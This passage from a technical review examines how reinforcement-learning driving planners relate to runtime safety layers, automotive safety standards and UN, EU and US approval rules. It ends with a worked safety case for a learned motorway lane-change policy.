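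In the extreme case, every movement appears unsafe and the robot stops, which robotics researchers call the freezing robot problem. Shen and colleagues describe planners that allow a small probability of collision instead of ruling out every possible collision. Other planners penalize positions that are safe but lead nowhere, so the robot takes a detour before it gets stuck. Both approaches make the robot more useful, but limiting the probability of collision gives a weaker guarantee and depends on an accurate forecast of what everyone else will do.

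False alarms are also dangerous. At ten checks a second, a safety layer that wrongly rejects one plan in 100,000 intervenes needlessly about every 2.8 hours of driving. If it responds by braking hard, a driver behind may hit the car.

Aradi's objection that such layers can't guarantee full coverage in complex scenes still holds. The proof by Prebet and colleagues is a clear advance, but it covers only one straight lane. No comparable proof exists for a junction with cyclists, a blocked lane and a police officer directing traffic, where it would be difficult even to define safe driving.

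### Whether the planner's training still matters

With a perfect safety layer, whether the car crashes would not depend on how the planner was trained. The car could still drive badly, because the layer can reject a bad lane change but can't help a planner that never finds a gap to merge into.

In the delivery-van trial by Huang and colleagues, for example, the safety layer didn't make up for the worse of the two training rewards.

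Training also affects how often the policy produces a dangerous plan that the safety layer has to catch, and the layer could miss any of them. CaRL's results with disturbed controls suggest that reinforcement learning could make such plans rarer by letting the policy practise recovering from its mistakes.

But reinforcement learning also carries a risk that imitation mostly avoids. If the safety layer is active during training, the policy gains reward by finding plans that pass the check, including ones that pass only because of a gap in it. For example, if the layer checks only the next four seconds, a policy could learn to approach a junction in a way that is acceptable for four seconds but leaves no good options in the fifth. A collision penalty discourages this only if the simulation includes the crash that follows. An imitation-trained planner can make the same mistake, but its training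 doesn't reward plans for passing the check.

Researchers could compare planners trained with and without reinforcement learning by counting the dangerous plans that the layer rejects from each. Neither of Waymo's two articles gives a rejection rate.

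## What safety standards and vehicle approval require

Before a planner goes on sale, its maker has to convince outside assessors and, in much of the world, a government authority that it is safe. In 2020, Aradi wrote that two standards for automotive software, ISO 26262 and Automotive SPICE, were "still far from addressing deep learning".

Some newer standards now cover AI. For example, version 4.0 of Automotive SPICE, released in 2023, has separate processes for specifying, training and testing machine-learning models. But there is still no agreed method for showing that a planner trained with reinforcement learning is safe enough.

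### The four main standards

**ISO 26262** deals with hazards caused by faults in electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily people could prevent the harm. A hazard with the worst rating on all three gets the strictest level, ASIL D. A driverless car that moves into an occupied motorway lane would probably get this level. The standard works well for the computer running a learned policy, where a memory error that changes the network's weights is an ordinary fault. It is less suited to dealing with bad driving, because a policy can cut in dangerously even when the hardware and program work perfectly.

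**ISO 21448**, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault, because the specification left something out or the system performs too poorly in some condition, such as low sun. Engineers search for these conditions, reduce the known dangers and test for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. Many failures of learned planners fall under this standard, including those of the self-play policy that crashed far more often among unfamiliar drivers. A team would have to list such weaknesses and show that each is rare enough.

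**ISO/PAS 8800**, from 2024, extends both approaches to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement to publish than a full standard. It requires developers to set safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data in a controlled way, analyze its possible errors, and argue that the evidence is sufficient. For a learned planner, that evidence would have to cover the simulator as well as the network.

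**UL 4600** first appeared in April 2020, shortly after Aradi's survey. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is safe. It lists topics the case must address, including machine learning, and requires an independent assessment, but sets no pass mark or number of test miles. A company may therefore use any training method if it can defend the result.

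These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but regulators do read them. A UN working group on AI lists all four among its references, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises vehicle regulation documents.

### Tracing a requirement to three million weights

ISO 26262 requires engineers to trace each software safety requirement to the part of the program that implements it and to the tests that check it. In a hand-written planner, they might trace a rule against moving in front of a fast-approaching car to one comparison in the code. In Gigaflow's policy, the same behaviour would be spread across three million weights that also control the rest of its driving.

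The standard's usual measures of test coverage don't help much either. For ASIL D, engineers measure how many of the program's branches their tests have exercised. But the program that runs a neural network is mostly a fixed series of matrix multiplications, so a test on one traffic scene can reach almost complete coverage without showing how the car would drive in another.

A team can instead link each requirement to a reward term, to simulated training situations where it applies, and to tests of the trained policy. The tests are needed because the reward term and training situations show only that the team tried to teach the behaviour, not that the policy learned it.

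The simulator also needs to be checked. ISO 26262 requires extra checks on a software tool if its errors could introduce a fault into the product that the team might not notice. These checks matter more with reinforcement learning because the planner learns to drive in the simulator, which may only be a test tool for an imitation-trained planner.

ISO 26262 allows two sufficiently independent components to share a safety requirement, with one developed to ASIL D and the other under ordinary quality management. Engineers could develop a runtime safety layer to ASIL D and the policy under quality management, but they would have to show that the two are sufficiently independent, which is difficult if both use the same perception system.

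### When a simulator generates the training data

Engineers can specify a dataset of recorded driving in advance, for instance by requiring a certain number of night-time lane changes, and then count them. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset, because its own actions determine which situations come next. As it gets better at avoiding crashes, it generates fewer of the near misses that an assessor most wants to see.

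The team can still document how the data is produced by recording the simulator version, the range of each setting, the behaviour of other drivers and any data the training program discards. Gigaflow's filter discards about 80% of its steps, so a count of simulated situations would greatly overstate how much data the policy learned from.

Simulation makes it easy to achieve one kind of completeness, the coverage of every combination of driving conditions. If engineers describe a lane change with ten properties, such as the speed of the car behind and the grip of the road, and divide each into five levels, there are $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, combinations. A trillion-step run could average about 100,000 steps on each, while a recorded dataset would contain no examples of many of them.

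But this covers only the ten properties the engineers thought of. In ISO 21448's terms, a simulator covers known hazards very well but is poor at revealing unknown ones. Engineers still need recorded driving to find unknown hazards, even if the policy never trains on it.

### The reward as a specification

The reward is the only formal statement of what the training tries to achieve, but it is not an adequate specification for the planner. Safety requirements often set limits that the car may not cross, while a reward only assigns a violation a penalty that other rewards can offset. The draft UN text quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" (ADS stands for automated driving system). In Gigaflow's cautious setting, the penalty for a collision at 10 m/s equals the reward for reaching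 four goals. With a larger penalty, it would take more goals to offset a collision, but collisions still wouldn't be prohibited.

Published rewards also leave out things that the law requires. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, gives several examples:

- The car has to signal its manoeuvres. Gigaflow's 12 actions control only its movement, so separate software would have to operate the indicators.
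- Its strategy for avoiding crashes should take account of how vulnerable other road users are. Gigaflow's collision penalty depends on speed and makes no distinction between a cyclist and a lorry.
- It has to anticipate danger from pedestrians and cyclists, including ones who are hidden from view. A policy can learn this only if its simulator hides people from it in training.

The policies can still be used, because other software can supply what they lack. But because of these gaps, a team should write its safety requirements separately from the reward and show which part of the car is responsible for each one. An assessor could review that list much more easily than a set of reward weights.

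### Approval rules at the UN, in the EU and in the US

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted common requirements for automated driving systems, which UN News (2026) describes as a shared method for validating them. The forum adopted them as two closely related texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

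Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the participating countries on 30 July 2026, which gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. For the global regulation, each country must also decide how much of it to put into national law.

Both drafts rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case, and its monitoring of vehicles after sale, rather than on a driving test with a fixed score, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The car has to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). This is a higher standard than the average driver, but nobody has given it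 a number. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it.

Since 2022, the EU has had its own rules for driverless vehicles in predefined areas or on fixed routes, and for automated valet parking. The European Commission added detailed specifications for valet parking in 2026. The manufacturer must show that the system is no riskier than manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant type of scenario. A planner that halved total crashes but doubled those with cyclists would therefore fail.

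The authority also tests the car on a track and checks its behaviour on real roads. Simulation can add evidence but can't replace the required physical tests, and the manufacturer has to show that simulated and physical results agree. The two can differ, as with REAP's CARLA-trained parking policy, which did well in simulation but never parked the real car.

The US has no federal approval step for driving software. Manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which must by law be objective. A flexible safety case is hard to reconcile with that requirement, and Sidley considers it almost certain that the US will not copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, asked for public comments on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). It has since begun to update its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety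 cases and testing. GlobalAutoRegs reports that comments are open until July 2027.

### Does the training method matter for approval?

The UN texts and EU rules neither ban nor favour reinforcement learning. Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026) describes the global regulation as technology-neutral, and Sidley notes that the draft required no specific technology.

Authorities can still ask how a planner was trained. Under the EU rules, the manufacturer has to identify its design methods and tools and show how it developed the system's decision-making. For a reinforcement-learned planner, this should include the reward, the simulator and the training program. If the system uses "continuous learning algorithms", the manufacturer also has to document how those algorithms process data. This requirement probably doesn't apply to the planners discussed so far, because their weights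 stay fixed once the car is on the road.

An approval authority may not know how to judge the answers. The proposal that led to the UN's AI group, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, warned that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing AI development. The group is now drafting a document on risks in specification, training, data, testing and operation. It plans to submit a formal version in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

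In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN consider requirements for end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. It was concerned that such systems are hard to understand, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. These concerns apply equally to end-to-end planners trained by imitation and those trained by reinforcement learning. DriveRL, which uses separate perception modules in the car, might fall outside any new requirements even though it was trained entirely by reinforcement learning.

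### Approving a planner again after retraining

The sharpest disagreement is over retraining. *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2022) records the responsible UN working party's position that a new version of approved AI software also needs approval. In October 2026, however, the Netherlands proposed auditing a manufacturer's AI processes, including how it trains, tests and changes its models. One stated advantage is that authorities wouldn't have to reapprove a model after each update.

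Approving every new version would be slow for a company that retrains every eight weeks. But approving only the process seems too weak for a reinforcement-learned planner, since a small change to the reward can unintentionally alter rare behaviour. A reasonable compromise would be to audit the process and run every new version through tests the manufacturer hasn't seen.

Monitoring can catch some of what those tests miss. Under the EU rules, the car records every aborted lane change along with the software version, so a sudden rise after an update would be visible before anyone was hurt. The European Commission has also tested warning signs on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near misses. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random normal drive about 88% of the time. That is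 good enough to reveal a worrying trend, but the company can't use it to predict how many deaths to expect.

### A safety case for a learned lane change

Suppose a company wants approval for a policy that decides when to change lanes on a motorway. It trained the policy with PPO in an object-level simulator. A conventional controller steers the car, and a safety layer can reject any lane change. The company's main claim is that lane changes create no unreasonable risk on dry motorways at up to 120 km/h. The table shows the support this claim would need.

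| Claim | Possible evidence | Is it available? |
|---|---|---|
| The team has identified the hazards of changing lanes | hazard analysis under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | yes, for known hazards |
| Some part of the car is responsible for each safety requirement | reviewed list linking requirements to software and tests | yes |
| Training covered the traffic the car will meet | simulator logs compared with recorded traffic | partly; human reactions to the car are hard to model |
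| The policy rarely proposes an unsafe lane change | tests in a second simulator, on a track and with a safety driver | yes, if the company does the tests |
| Simulated results match the road | the same manoeuvres in simulation and on a track | partly; good for braking, weak for other drivers |
| The safety layer rejects unsafe proposals | code review and tests with deliberately dangerous plans | partly; depends on correct perception |
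| The policy and the safety layer rarely fail together | analysis of shared sensors and software, real failure data | mostly lacking |
| A retrained version is no less safe | repeated tests and monitoring | partly; lacking for very rare failures |

The safety layer matters so much to this argument because showing safety directly would take a great deal of driving. Suppose the company's target is at most one crash per 10 million lane changes. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 30 million lane changes without a crash. At one lane change every 5 km, that is 150 million km.

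The company could split the target between the policy and the safety layer. It might aim to show that the policy proposes an unsafe lane change at most once in 10,000 lane changes, and that the safety layer misses at most one in 1,000 of those unsafe proposals. Showing the first takes 30,000 lane changes without an unsafe proposal, or 150,000 km of driving, which a small test fleet can manage. Showing the second takes 3,000 unsafe proposals, all of which the layer has to catch.

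Splitting the target does not by itself reduce road testing, because the policy would need 30 million lane changes to make 3,000 unsafe proposals. Engineers can reduce it by creating dangerous plans in simulation or on a track and feeding them to the safety layer. This is valid only if those plans are as hard for the layer to catch as the policy's real mistakes. A plan that steers into a visible lorry is easy to invent, but the most important mistakes are those the policy makes because perception has missed a motorcycle, which the safety layer may miss too.

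A rule-based lane-change planner would make some of this easier, because the company could trace its requirements to code and wouldn't need to justify any training data. It would still need evidence that the planner and the safety layer don't fail together, which would be just as hard to get.
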